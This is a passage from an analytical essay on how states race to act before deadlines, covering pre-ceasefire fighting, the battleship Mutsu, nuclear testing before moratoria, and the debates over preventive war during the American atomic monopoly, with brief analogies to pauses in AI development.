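Min also compares the fighting in the 60 days before and after each of 143 rounds of negotiation that did not end the war. The fighting favours one side more heavily after the talks. His measure of this imbalance rises by 0.225, or about 0.3 standard deviations, based on the typical variance within a war of 0.594 that he reports. The shift tends to favour the state that was attacked at the start of the war, which Min attributes to the talks giving it time to mobilise. He finds the effect mainly after the first failed round.

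Enhance Plus is a similar case, although the October talks were far from the first in that war. If the two sides had signed on 31 October, much of the cargo sent by sea would have arrived too late.

Sticher (2021), in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, explains why leaders in civil wars might fight hard even when they want a settlement. At first, each leader prefers to win the war and accepts a ceasefire only to rest, rearm or catch the enemy off guard. Later, leaders prefer a settlement but think they can get better terms by showing their strength, so they fight while negotiating. Eventually they decide that more fighting will not improve the terms and may make the other side harder to trust. They then try to keep violence down, although they may still fight if the enemy keeps attacking or their own supporters turn against a ceasefire.

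Sticher focuses mostly on fighting as a signal to the other side. In a land grab, the fighters also want to keep what they take, and that motive may grow stronger as the truce approaches. Her account still suggests that a final rush is most likely before leaders reach the last of her stages, because after that they should have less use for a few more villages. In Vietnam, Hanoi and Saigon each still expected to defeat the other, and the agreement was largely a bargain between Hanoi and Washington. Both Vietnamese governments saw the ceasefire as another phase of the war, and their soldiers fought over hamlets accordingly. At Kumsong, China wanted the armistice but was still trying to force South Korea to accept it, which resembles Sticher's second stage.

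Sticher compares patterns of violence and ceasefires in six conflicts (Colombia, Indonesia, Nepal, the Philippines, Senegal and Sudan) and finds support for the theory. The comparisons follow whole peace processes, so they are not designed to isolate the last few days before a truce.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo built the largest collection of civil-war ceasefires, based on Uppsala University's conflict data. It lists 2,202 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020, with the start date and type of each, but not how much fighting came just before. Uppsala separately publishes dated records of deadly clashes, which could be combined with the ceasefire data to measure that fighting.

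No published study appears to have measured, across many wars, whether fighting rises in the final days before a ceasefire. A simple before-and-after comparison would not settle the question, because leaders sometimes call a truce in response to a surge of violence. A better test would take only ceasefires that both sides knew about in advance and compare those that left each army where it stood with those that sent both back to an older line. If soldiers are racing for land, fighting should rise more before the first kind. Records of deaths would still miss hamlets that changed hands without any shooting.

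## Weapons tests and shipbuilding before arms limits

In 1972 American officials hurried aircraft and tanks to Saigon because they expected a ban on new deliveries. Governments that negotiate limits on their own weapons also expect a deadline, and they can sometimes help set it.

### The battleship Mutsu

Japan commissioned the battleship *Mutsu* on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before the Washington naval conference opened. At the first session the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and by naming the ships each should scrap. His list included *Mutsu*, which he described as launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers replied that it was already in service.

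The dates give only weak support to popular accounts that Japan rushed *Mutsu* into service to save it. The ship took about 17 months from launch to commissioning, compared with about a year for its sister ship *Nagato*. President Warren Harding did not invite the powers to Washington until the summer of 1921, so a rush to beat the conference could have shortened only the last few months of work.

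Commissioning *Mutsu* was not enough to save it. According to the Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*, Admiral Kato, head of the Japanese delegation, accepted the American fleet ratio unconditionally but pleaded for *Mutsu* because feeling about the ship was so strong in Japan. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Battleship Blogging* (2005), the Japanese also argued that schoolchildren had helped pay for it.

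The other powers wanted something in return. On 13 December Hughes proposed that the United States finish two ships, the *Colorado* and the *Washington*. The British delegate, Arthur Balfour, protested that Britain had nothing comparable, according to the Navy General Board, a naval history site. According to an official statement in the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, the United States would still finish those two ships, which were about 90% complete, and scrap two older ones. The final treaty replaced the *Washington* with the *West Virginia*, and the US Navy later sank the unfinished *Washington* as a target. Britain got permission to build two new ships with 16-inch guns.

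The powers had to break up most of their other unfinished capital ships or convert them into aircraft carriers. According to Old Tokyo, a history site, *Mutsu* received a special exemption.

Hughes's plan would have left the world with two battleships carrying 16-inch guns, the American *Maryland* and the Japanese *Nagato*. The treaty allowed seven: three American, two Japanese and two British. Compared with the plan, Japan gained one such ship and its two rivals gained four between them. If Japan did hurry to finish *Mutsu*, it is not clear that this made its navy relatively stronger.

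### The last tests of 1958

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. The National Security Archive notes that this put Washington under great political pressure. The Soviet Union gave up little at first, because it had just finished a long series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one in the Pacific, called *Hardtack*.

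President Dwight Eisenhower's science advisers thought a test ban would "freeze the edge" that the United States had in nuclear weapons. On 22 August, Eisenhower gave ten weeks' notice that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva.

| 1958 | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 2 | 15 | 0 |
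| April | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| May | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| June | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| July | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| August | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| September | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| October | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| November | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 77 | 36 | 5 |

The American column follows the dates in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015).

The best evidence of haste is how the American test plans grew. In November 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, planned 22 shots in the Pacific. By late January it planned 25, but its chairman attributed the increase to the armed forces' demand for more types of weapon. In the spring, according to *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official history from the U.S. Department of Energy, the laboratories and the military realised that these might be their last tests and "rushed to add shots". Eisenhower approved seven more for the Pacific in June, and that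 series ended with 35.

Testing was more rushed in Nevada. Six days after Eisenhower's announcement, the commission asked him to approve 16 tests there. It asked him to approve changes five more times, and between 12 September and 30 October it carried out 37 tests, including four on each of two days. As tunnels and shafts ran short, the testers fired some devices inside small buildings covered with earth. Fallout drifted over Los Angeles, and the mayor telephoned to complain. The last bomb hung from a balloon throughout 31 October while officials waited for safer weather, and they cancelled the test at midnight.

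Many of these tests were very small. Eighteen of the 37 were safety experiments, which check that a weapon won't produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off by accident. All 37 together released about 46 kilotons, according to the official list. Published estimates for the 17 Soviet tests in October add up to nearly 11 megatons, more than 200 times as much. The American rush therefore looks larger than the Soviet one by number of tests but smaller by total yield.

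The Soviet Union had resumed testing on 30 September. It tested again on 1 and 3 November, after the American deadline, and the official American history describes this as a "mad rush" that did not quite finish in time. That description holds only if the Soviet government had accepted the deadline. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had agreed to attend the talks but ridiculed Eisenhower's proposal, so he may not have considered the November tests late.

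Some of the American increase would have happened without a moratorium. The number of tests had already risen from 18 in 1956 to 32 in 1957, and the atomic stockpile had grown quickly before 1954, when no limit was expected. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the record year partly to the coming moratorium and partly to the momentum of the arms race. But momentum can't explain why the Nevada programme more than doubled in the nine weeks after the commission submitted its plan.

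### Catching up in 1961 and 1962

The moratorium lasted until September 1961, while negotiators in Geneva argued over inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that inspectors might discover how much it had exaggerated its nuclear forces. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first.

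The Soviet Union resumed testing first, announcing its decision on 30 August 1961 and testing two days later. In the next 60 days it carried out 50 atmospheric tests. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, their total yield exceeded that of all countries' earlier test series combined. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground tests in Nevada on 15 September and approved a Pacific series, *Dominic*, the following March. The United States carried out 10 tests in 1961 and 96 in 1962, its highest total for any year.

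In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In hindsight, the surge in testing before the treaty looks like a rush to test in the open air while it was still allowed, but countries also test heavily to catch up after a pause or to impress a rival. Each motive should leave a different pattern. A last-chance rush should build up towards a deadline. Catching up should produce a burst as soon as a pause ends, whether or not anyone expects another pause. Tests meant to impress a rival should be conspicuous and may have little technical use.

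The Soviet tests of 1961 fit the second and third patterns. The Soviet Union had no deadline to beat, and its designers had almost three years of untested ideas. A series that large must have taken months to prepare, so the decision was probably not sudden. The biggest bomb yielded about 50 megatons, though it was designed to yield 100. No military target required a bomb that size, and the Soviet Union tested it during a crisis over Berlin. The American tests of 1962 were also mostly an effort to catch up, and the United States was under political pressure to answer the Soviet series.

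In August 1962 a Soviet delegate proposed ending all tests on 1 January 1963, and Kennedy accepted this as a target. That gave some reason to hurry, and the Soviet Union tested intensively until 25 December. However, its series had begun before the proposal, and the official American history describes it as a response to *Dominic*. The possible deadline therefore did not start the surge, though it may have affected the pace in the last few months.

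Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere in 1963. Khrushchev proposed the partial ban on 2 July and negotiators initialled it on 25 July, which left too little time to organise a test series. Kennedy had also announced in June that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained.

### France, China and India

The next big deadline was the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in September 1996. France had suspended its tests in 1992, but in June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced up to eight more, to finish checking a new warhead and to collect data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. France carried out six in less than five months, about as many as in all of 1991, and then stopped for good. It was catching up on work interrupted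 in 1992, but it was also using its last chance to test, since the simulation data would have been much less urgent if it had expected to go on testing.

China kept testing while it still could, but it did not test more often as the treaty approached. It carried out two tests a year from 1994 to 1996, roughly its usual rate. The last was on 29 July 1996, and China began a moratorium the next day.

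India's case is harder to judge. It tested one device in 1974 and did not test again for more than twenty years. In late 1995, with the treaty under negotiation, Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's government prepared to test but called it off after American intelligence noticed the preparations and Washington objected. India refused to sign the treaty in 1996. It tested five devices in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own later that month.

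The argument that the timetable influenced India rests on the treaty's rules for entry into force. The treaty could not take effect until 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. If it was not in force three years after opening for signature, in late 1999, the countries that had ratified it could meet to discuss how to speed up ratification. Indian officials expected pressure to join at that point, and testing before then would be less damaging to India than testing afterwards. India also declared a moratorium as soon as it had finished testing, as one would expect of a government that wanted to test before it lost the opportunity.

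The timetable explains the preparations of 1995 better than the tests of 1998. The Bharatiya Janata Party had promised in its manifesto to exercise the option of acquiring nuclear weapons, and it tested less than two months after taking office. Pakistan had tested a new missile that April. The change of government is probably enough to explain the month of India's tests, but the approaching deadline may help explain why governments of different parties both prepared to test within three years. The deadline was only political, because India had not signed the treaty and it could not enter into force without India.

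### Did the rush cancel the benefit?

The Washington treaty still prevented far more shipbuilding than the quarrel over *Mutsu* caused. The quarrel led to five extra battleships, while the United States alone gave up 13 of the 16 capital ships in its building programme, converting two of those 13 into carriers.

By a rough calculation, the rush to test before the 1958 moratorium offset at most about half of the reduction that followed. At its 1957 rate of 32 tests a year, the United States would have carried out about 92 tests during the moratorium, but it carried out none until it resumed testing in September 1961. It carried out 45 more tests in 1958 than in 1957, and the moratorium may not have caused all of that increase.

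The number of tests may understate how much the laboratories learned from them. The physicist Edward Teller told Eisenhower that the *Hardtack* tests had improved American weapons by a factor of two to five. Teller was arguing for more tests at the time, so he had a reason to make them sound productive. But the results gave weapon scientists enough data to keep them busy for a year or two, so the three-year ban set them back by less than three years.

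Gaps in the arms limits did the powers more harm than the rush to build and test before the limits. After the Washington treaty, navies competed in building cruisers, whose numbers it did not restrict. During the nuclear test moratorium, Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments with tiny amounts of fissile material, which Eisenhower ruled were not weapons tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout, but the United States carried out more than 700 underground tests over the next three decades. Two former government scientists, George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, later wrote that the treaty had made continued weapons development "politically respectable".

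### Notice, ceilings and earlier dates

Short notice helps prevent a rush because a government can't finish a ship or prepare a test in a few weeks. Hughes gave the navies no notice, and the negotiators of 1963 gave the testers about three weeks. In 1974, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons but agreed not to apply the limit until 31 March 1976. The U.S. Department of Energy records a series of high-yield American tests that March. The United States carried out 20 tests in 1976, two fewer than in 1975, so the long delay seems to have affected the size and timing of tests more than their number.

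Announcing a limit late doesn't prevent a rush if people already expect the limit. The American laboratories began adding tests in the spring of 1958, months before Eisenhower chose a date to halt testing.

How much a cut-off rule rewards haste depends on how the negotiators count. Completing the last tenth of a 30,000-ton ship adds 30,000 tons to a navy's allowance if only finished ships count, but only 3,000 if unfinished ships count in proportion to the work done. American officials used the second method at Washington to calculate the ratio between the fleets, but whether a ship was finished still mattered a great deal in deciding which ships to keep. If everything under construction counts, the rush is to start building rather than to finish. In an agreement signed in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start new silos for long-range missiles after 1 July.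 A side that wanted more silos would have had to start digging them in the five weeks between the signing and that date.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this incentive by using an earlier reference date. It opened for signature in July 1968 but recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no country could gain that status by testing in the eighteen months between those dates. No new country tested in that period, but this is weak evidence because few could have done so. An earlier date also does not remove the military reasons for wanting a bomb.

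The main drawback of a cutoff date set in the past is that states it disadvantages may refuse to join. India rejected the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and its tests in 1974 and 1998 could not qualify it as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty only after the other powers made an exception for the battleship *Mutsu*.

Backdating a limit works for ships because a navy can scrap any it finished after the cutoff. But nobody can take back what a laboratory learned from a weapons test, or what a company learned by training an AI model just before a pause. Negotiators who want to limit tests can still give little notice before the limit takes effect, or restrict the weapons that the tests were meant to improve.

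## The American atomic monopoly and the case for striking early

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and after that no treaty could take the knowledge away. A state in this situation has a *window*, a period in which it can still win a war that it might lose later. The American window stayed open after the first Soviet test because the Soviet Union needed several more years to build enough bombs and bombers to devastate the United States. By the end of 1954 it had largely closed, and the United States had not attacked.

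### A lead that grew while it lost value

| End of year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

The American figures are totals the government later declassified. The Soviet ones are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who track nuclear arsenals. The American lead in numbers grew every year, and in 1954 the United States still had about eleven times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. But it was losing its safety from retaliation, since even a small part of the Soviet stockpile could have destroyed the largest American cities.

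Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, thought a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Groves expected the Soviet Union to take up to twenty, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had been buying up the best deposits then known since 1944, which was itself an attempt to claim a position before rivals could. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. It repeated those dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August.

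Later forecasts were better. The National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), a secret review of American strategy, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. It judged that by mid-1954 a surprise attack could seriously damage the United States. Officials now had a fairly definite date to worry about, which they had never had for the first Soviet bomb.

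### Who wanted to strike first

American planners in the late 1940s thought of the bomb mainly as a way to win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that successive war plans all opened with a quick atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. Nobody had a reliable defence against bombers, so the planners saw a large advantage in destroying the enemy's bombers before they took off.

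In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before a potential enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this and told him that the decision was political. In a covering letter, James Forrestal, by then secretary of defence, wrote of atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack, although the word normally means a response to one.

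Much of this was closer to preemption than to preventive war, because the board feared an attack the enemy was already preparing. General Orvil Anderson went further in a report on the bombing of Japan, arguing that an enemy who builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war. By that standard, the Soviet bomb programme was enough to justify an American attack.

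In the late summer of 1950 the argument became public. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Days later Anderson, who now ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The Air Force removed him. Matthews stayed in office for almost another year, then became ambassador to Ireland. According to Time's *Background For War*, Truman silenced official discussion of the subject, but ordinary Americans kept talking about it.

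Some people outside the government, including Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, also favoured threatening the Soviet Union while it had no bomb. Scholars still disagree about what Russell meant. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that he publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he wanted to threaten war on certain conditions in order to prevent one. The difference matters because a threat could have prevented the power shift without a war, if the Soviet Union had given in and accepted international control of atomic energy with inspections. If it had refused, Russell would have had to either support war or accept that the threat was empty.

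It is hard to say how widespread such views were. The strategist Bernard Brodie later wrote that preventive war had been a live issue before 1950 for "a very small but earnest minority". The historian Marc Trachtenberg disagrees, arguing in *A Wasting Asset* (winter 1988–89) that worry about the shifting nuclear balance ran through official thinking from 1949 to 1954 and affected far more than the opinions of a few generals. In a later H-Diplo roundtable on his work, two of the three reviewers thought he slightly overstated the impulse towards preventive war. Part of the disagreement may come from counting different people, since few officials wanted to start a war but many more paid close attention to how long the American advantage would last.

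### How Truman and Eisenhower refused

Truman wrote in his memoirs that many military men had advocated preventive war and that he thought it foolish, since war prevents nothing "except peace". He published this in the mid-1950s, and Gentile thinks Truman read later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s. NSC-68 is better evidence because officials wrote it before the opportunity to strike early had passed.

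Truman ordered the review on 31 January 1950, the same day he told scientists to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting from February to April, as *America's Cold Warrior* describes. His team compared four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western hemisphere, going to war soon, and building up quickly. They rejected war partly because they thought the Soviet government would not surrender after an atomic attack and could still use its army to dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also thought a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, even if most Americans supported the war once it began. But if a Soviet attack was on its way, they wanted American forces to strike before it arrived, if possible.

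Eisenhower also faced the question of whether to strike early. When he took office in January 1953, the United States had about 800 bombs, and that August the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. According to Gilbert, in *Preempt or Prevent*, a committee under the retired Air Force general James Doolittle considered an ultimatum that would give the Soviet Union a set period to come to terms or face war. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious danger. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this went against the country's principles.

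Eisenhower considered preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the strain of staying ready for decades for a sudden atomic attack. If that strain became unbearable, he thought, Americans might have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By the following summer he had decided against it. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and in January 1955 he approved a security policy that explicitly rejected it.

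### Why the rising side cannot buy peace

The commitment problem explains why a declining state is tempted to strike early. Fearon asks why the two sides don't make a deal instead, since war destroys things they both want. A small example shows where the deal breaks down.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. A war costs the declining side 0.1 whenever it happens. That side has a 0.8 chance of winning now but only 0.4 in the second period. If it fights now, it can expect

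0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

If it stays at peace, the most the rising side can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the declining side could get only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war, so the rising side will offer it 0.3 and no more. The best possible peace is therefore worth

1 + 0.3 = 1.3,

and the declining side does better by fighting.

Both sides would prefer a different bargain. If the rising side could bind itself to leave the declining side 0.5 in the second period, the declining side would get 1.5 in total, the same as from war. The rising side would keep 0.5, while a war now would be worth only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it, assuming it bears the same cost. But in the second period the rising side can offer 0.3 instead without starting a war, and nothing makes it keep its earlier promise.

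The size of the expected fall decides the outcome. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.6, the rising side will have to leave it 0.5 in the second period. Peace is then worth 1.5, the same as war. More generally, if the chance of winning is *p* now and *q* later, the declining side prefers war when

*q* < 2*p* − 1.

A state whose chance of winning now is *p* has reason to fight over a future decline only if its later chance would fall below 2*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.6, that threshold is 0.2. If *p* is 0.5 or less, the threshold is zero or less, so no decline, however steep, gives the state a reason to fight.

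Surprisingly, the cost of war does not appear in the formula. A higher cost makes fighting now less attractive, but it also lets the rising side offer less later. The two effects cancel until the later offer reaches zero, which happens at a cost of 0.4 with the original odds. The rising side can't demand more than the whole prize, so beyond that point a higher cost only makes fighting now less attractive. In this model, making war more destructive prevents it only if the cost rises above 0.6, where the declining side prefers peace.

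Powell generalises the point to large, rapid shifts in power. The rising side can compensate its rival only with what it has to give before the shift. In the example, it can give at most 1, but the declining side needs at least 1.2 to offset its later losses.

### Hidden arming and useful territory

A weapons programme is a choice, unlike the power shifts discussed so far, which happen on their own, as changes in population do. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that this changes the problem, because a state that expects its rival to attack if it arms may decide not to arm.

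Suppose the stronger side's chance of winning a war is 0.8 in each of two periods, unless the weaker side builds a new weapon that would reduce it to 0.4. If the weaker side builds openly, the stronger side attacks, and the weaker side can expect a total of 0.3. If it doesn't build, it can keep the peace by giving the stronger side 0.8 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, which leaves it with 0.5. It should therefore stay unarmed rather than arm openly. But if it builds in secret, it can give 0.8 in the first period and only 0.3 in the second, and keep 0.9 less the cost of the weapon.

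The stronger side knows this and has to guess whether its rival is arming. If it puts the chance at *s*, it expects its later odds to be 0.8 − 0.4*s*, which is below the critical 0.6 when *s* exceeds one half. It then prefers to attack, and it may well attack a rival with no weapon programme, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A government that suspected a rival of hiding an advanced AI project would face the same problem.

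The Soviet bomb fits half of this account. Stalin's government hid its programme well enough that the CIA's estimate of when it would produce a bomb was off by nearly four years. But American leaders never doubted that the programme existed, and Stalin did not need to hide that to avoid an attack. Debs and Monteiro argue in their later work that the United States would have lost too much in a war with the Soviet Union for the threat of one to stop Stalin.

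Fearon took up a related case in a 1996 paper on bargaining over things that themselves bring power. A side that gains land with factories or a mountain pass becomes stronger and can then demand more. Fearon found that this need not lead to war. If power changes gradually with territory, the stronger side can take a little at a time. The other side loses less by giving up each piece than by fighting, so it may give up a great deal without a war. War becomes a danger when a single piece can't be divided and would sharply change the odds of winning. American planners saw the industry of Western Europe in roughly this way. They feared that if the Soviet Union gained control of it, the United States might not be able to catch up.

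### Why the United States held back

The simplest explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. At the end of 1947 it had 13, none of them assembled, and a team of several dozen men needed about two days to put one together. A war plan from late 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, when the United States had about 50. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon reported on what such an attack would achieve if every bomb arrived. According to Gentile, the committee found that the bombing would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Holloway writes that the next emergency war plan assumed an atomic attack on this scale would not defeat the Soviet Union.

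That finding matters more in the model than the number of bombs. If an atomic offensive would probably lead to a long war with an uncertain end, the American chance of winning was well below 0.8 and may have been no better than even. But the model probably overstates how attractive peace was. In it, the rising side can delay war by conceding the whole prize in the first period, whereas Stalin backed a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded Berlin. If the United States was getting only 0.7 of the prize from peace in the first period, with later odds of 0.4 as before, war would have been the better choice at any chance of winning above 0.55, compared with 0.7 under a full first-period concession.

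Eisenhower had more than a thousand bombs by the end of 1953, so a shortage can't explain his decision. The Soviet army in Europe mattered throughout. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and American planners expected the Soviet Union to overrun much of the continent in any war. Their first plans called for American troops to withdraw from Europe. By 1948 they aimed to hold the Soviets at the Rhine, which still meant giving up most of Germany. A preventive war might therefore have led the Soviet Union to occupy the countries the war was meant to protect. Later research found that only about a third of the 175 Soviet divisions in American estimates were at full strength, but Truman had to rely on what his advisers believed at the time.

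Some writers put more weight on morality. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the strong American aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason. The objection was to striking first rather than to harming civilians. Military planners treated the suffering of Soviet civilians as a bonus, and the United States had burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945. There is good evidence that the objection was sincere, including the passage in NSC-68, which its drafters did not write for the public. It is much harder to show that the objection changed any decision, because until about 1951 the military advice was also against striking, so no president had to turn down a war that he expected to win easily.

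Eisenhower came closer than Truman to choosing an early strike. The way he put the question to Dulles suggests that morality alone did not settle it for him. His stated reasons for refusing mostly concerned what would follow a victory. He had far more bombs than Truman, but by then Soviet bombs could reach America's allies and some could probably reach the United States, so he could no longer expect to escape retaliation. The United States did not have both a large stockpile and little to fear in any year under either president.

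Wrong forecasts help explain the calm before September 1949, because a president who expected a Soviet bomb in about 1953 had no urgent decision to make in 1948. But even a correct forecast would probably not have led to war, because the United States would still have had only 50 bombs. After the Soviet test, officials could no longer assume that the monopoly would last.

Another reason was that many officials did not expect Stalin to start a major war. The American diplomat George Kennan thought him far more cautious than Hitler, and early postwar studies concluded that the Soviet Union would avoid a major conflict for several years. A power shift frightens people less if they doubt that the rising side will use its new strength to attack.

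These reasons overlap, but their importance changed over time. The small stockpile and the Soviet army are probably enough to explain why Truman did not attack before 1950. After about 1952, the harm expected from a war seems to have mattered more than any lack of military means, and moral objections made it easier to refuse to attack.

The American case fits poorly with one theory of preventive war. Levy reports Dale Copeland's argument that a power shift is more dangerous when there are only two great powers, because the declining state has little hope of finding an ally strong enough to protect it later, and no third power can take advantage if a war exhausts it. On this view, the United States should have been unusually willing to fight in about 1950. Levy suggests it might not have been because elected leaders take the political blame for a war they start, but can leave the consequences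 of waiting to their successors.

### What it did instead

The United States tried to prevent the shift in power, and when that failed, it tried to make the shift smaller. In June 1946 it proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. Soviet negotiators wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. To the Soviets, the American plan looked rather like a cut-off rule that would leave only the United States with the knowledge.

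In April 1949 the United States and its allies signed the North Atlantic Treaty. NSC-68 then called for a fast build-up, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, Truman had not formally approved it when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) adds that officials had fought bitterly over it. The Korean War largely settled the argument about money. Truman had asked for about $13.5 billion for defence for the next fiscal year, and Congress eventually provided about $48 billion. The United States sent more divisions to Germany and began building many more bombers. It tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, nine months before the first Soviet one.

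Rearmament can keep a state from having to fight later at worse odds, with less risk than a preventive war. In the two-period example, a state that can keep its later chance of winning at 0.6, instead of letting it fall to 0.4, has no reason to fight now. But the rival may build faster too, and the Soviet Union started its own build-up in 1950 and 1951.

Trachtenberg thinks the changing balance affected American policy even on questions much smaller than whether to start a general war. In his account, American leaders were cautious in the first year of the Korean War because they felt weak, and became more willing to escalate as the build-up took effect. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved plans to carry the war into China with atomic weapons if the armistice talks failed. Fighting ended in July, so we don't know whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plans. If Trachtenberg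 is right, looking only for a preventive war would miss much of the window's effect on policy.

Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, describes two other ways that windows make war more likely. A declining state may hurry its diplomacy to settle a dispute while it is still strong, and make mistakes in its haste. Or it may give up on negotiating because it expects the rising state to break any agreement later.

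### How often states act on their windows

In a 1984 article, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found little evidence that states take advantage of windows of opportunity. Germany passed up an especially good one in 1905. Japan had just beaten Russia, so France would have had to fight almost alone.

Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 that windows arguably caused. He thinks real windows are rare and that leaders often imagine them or exaggerate their size. The count therefore includes wars in which leaders feared a decline that was not coming or was slower than they thought. That makes the theory more useful for explaining wars but harder to test, because historians must establish what leaders believed as well as how strong their states were.

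More recent data give the theory less support. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, examines 88 interventions and wars since 1945. Weaker parties started a significant share of the wars, and in many cases he finds no sign that the attackers tried to assess the balance of power. He finds miscalculation in nearly three quarters of the cases. His earlier data on wars since 1648, described in *The Past and Future of War*, gave no support to theories that trace war to one great power overtaking another. He thinks leaders went to war for standing far more often than for security. He and Van Evera agree that leaders judge badly, but Van Evera thinks they misread a balance they worry about, whereas Lebow finds that many hardly consider it.

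The highest estimate comes from *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006). Lindley studied the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 that caused more than a thousand battle casualties, using databases that label some states *revisionist*, meaning they wanted to overturn the existing order. In 53 wars, a revisionist state attacked one content with that order, and he counts these as ordinary aggression. In 15 wars, or 19%, a contented state attacked a revisionist one. He counts these as pre-emptive or preventive because he reasons that a contented state would only have attacked if it felt threatened.

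That leaves 11 doubtful wars, in which both sides were revisionist or neither was. Counting all of them brings the total to 26, or 33%. Lindley estimates how many to count by comparing the attackers' strength. In the 15 clear cases, the attackers had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power, while the aggressors had 70%. The average for all 26 is 48%, roughly what one would expect if eight of the 11 doubtful wars resembled the clear ones. He therefore settles on 23 wars, or 29%.

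This method produces some strange results. It counts the Vietnam War as pre-emptive or preventive because the United States was the contented state and the databases record it as the attacker. Lindley knows this but kept the coding to avoid selective changes. A more serious problem is that any attack by a revisionist state on a contented one counts only as aggression, even if the revisionist attacks because it expects its chances to get worse. Japan in 1941 wanted an empire, but it also feared that it was falling behind the United States.

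His use of relative strength is also doubtful for preventive wars. The theory predicts that a declining state will attack while it is still ahead, as the United States could have done in 1950. Levy says weaker states rarely fight preventive wars against stronger ones, and treats Japan in 1941 as an exception. A weak attacker may be desperate, as Lindley suggests, or may have misjudged its chances.

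These comparisons also rely on an index of power that combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, number of soldiers and military spending. Levy points out that such measures miss sudden jumps in power, like those from completing a railway or a nuclear weapon. For example, the Soviet Union's score for 1949 would have been the same if its bomb had failed to explode.

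### The windows that nobody counts

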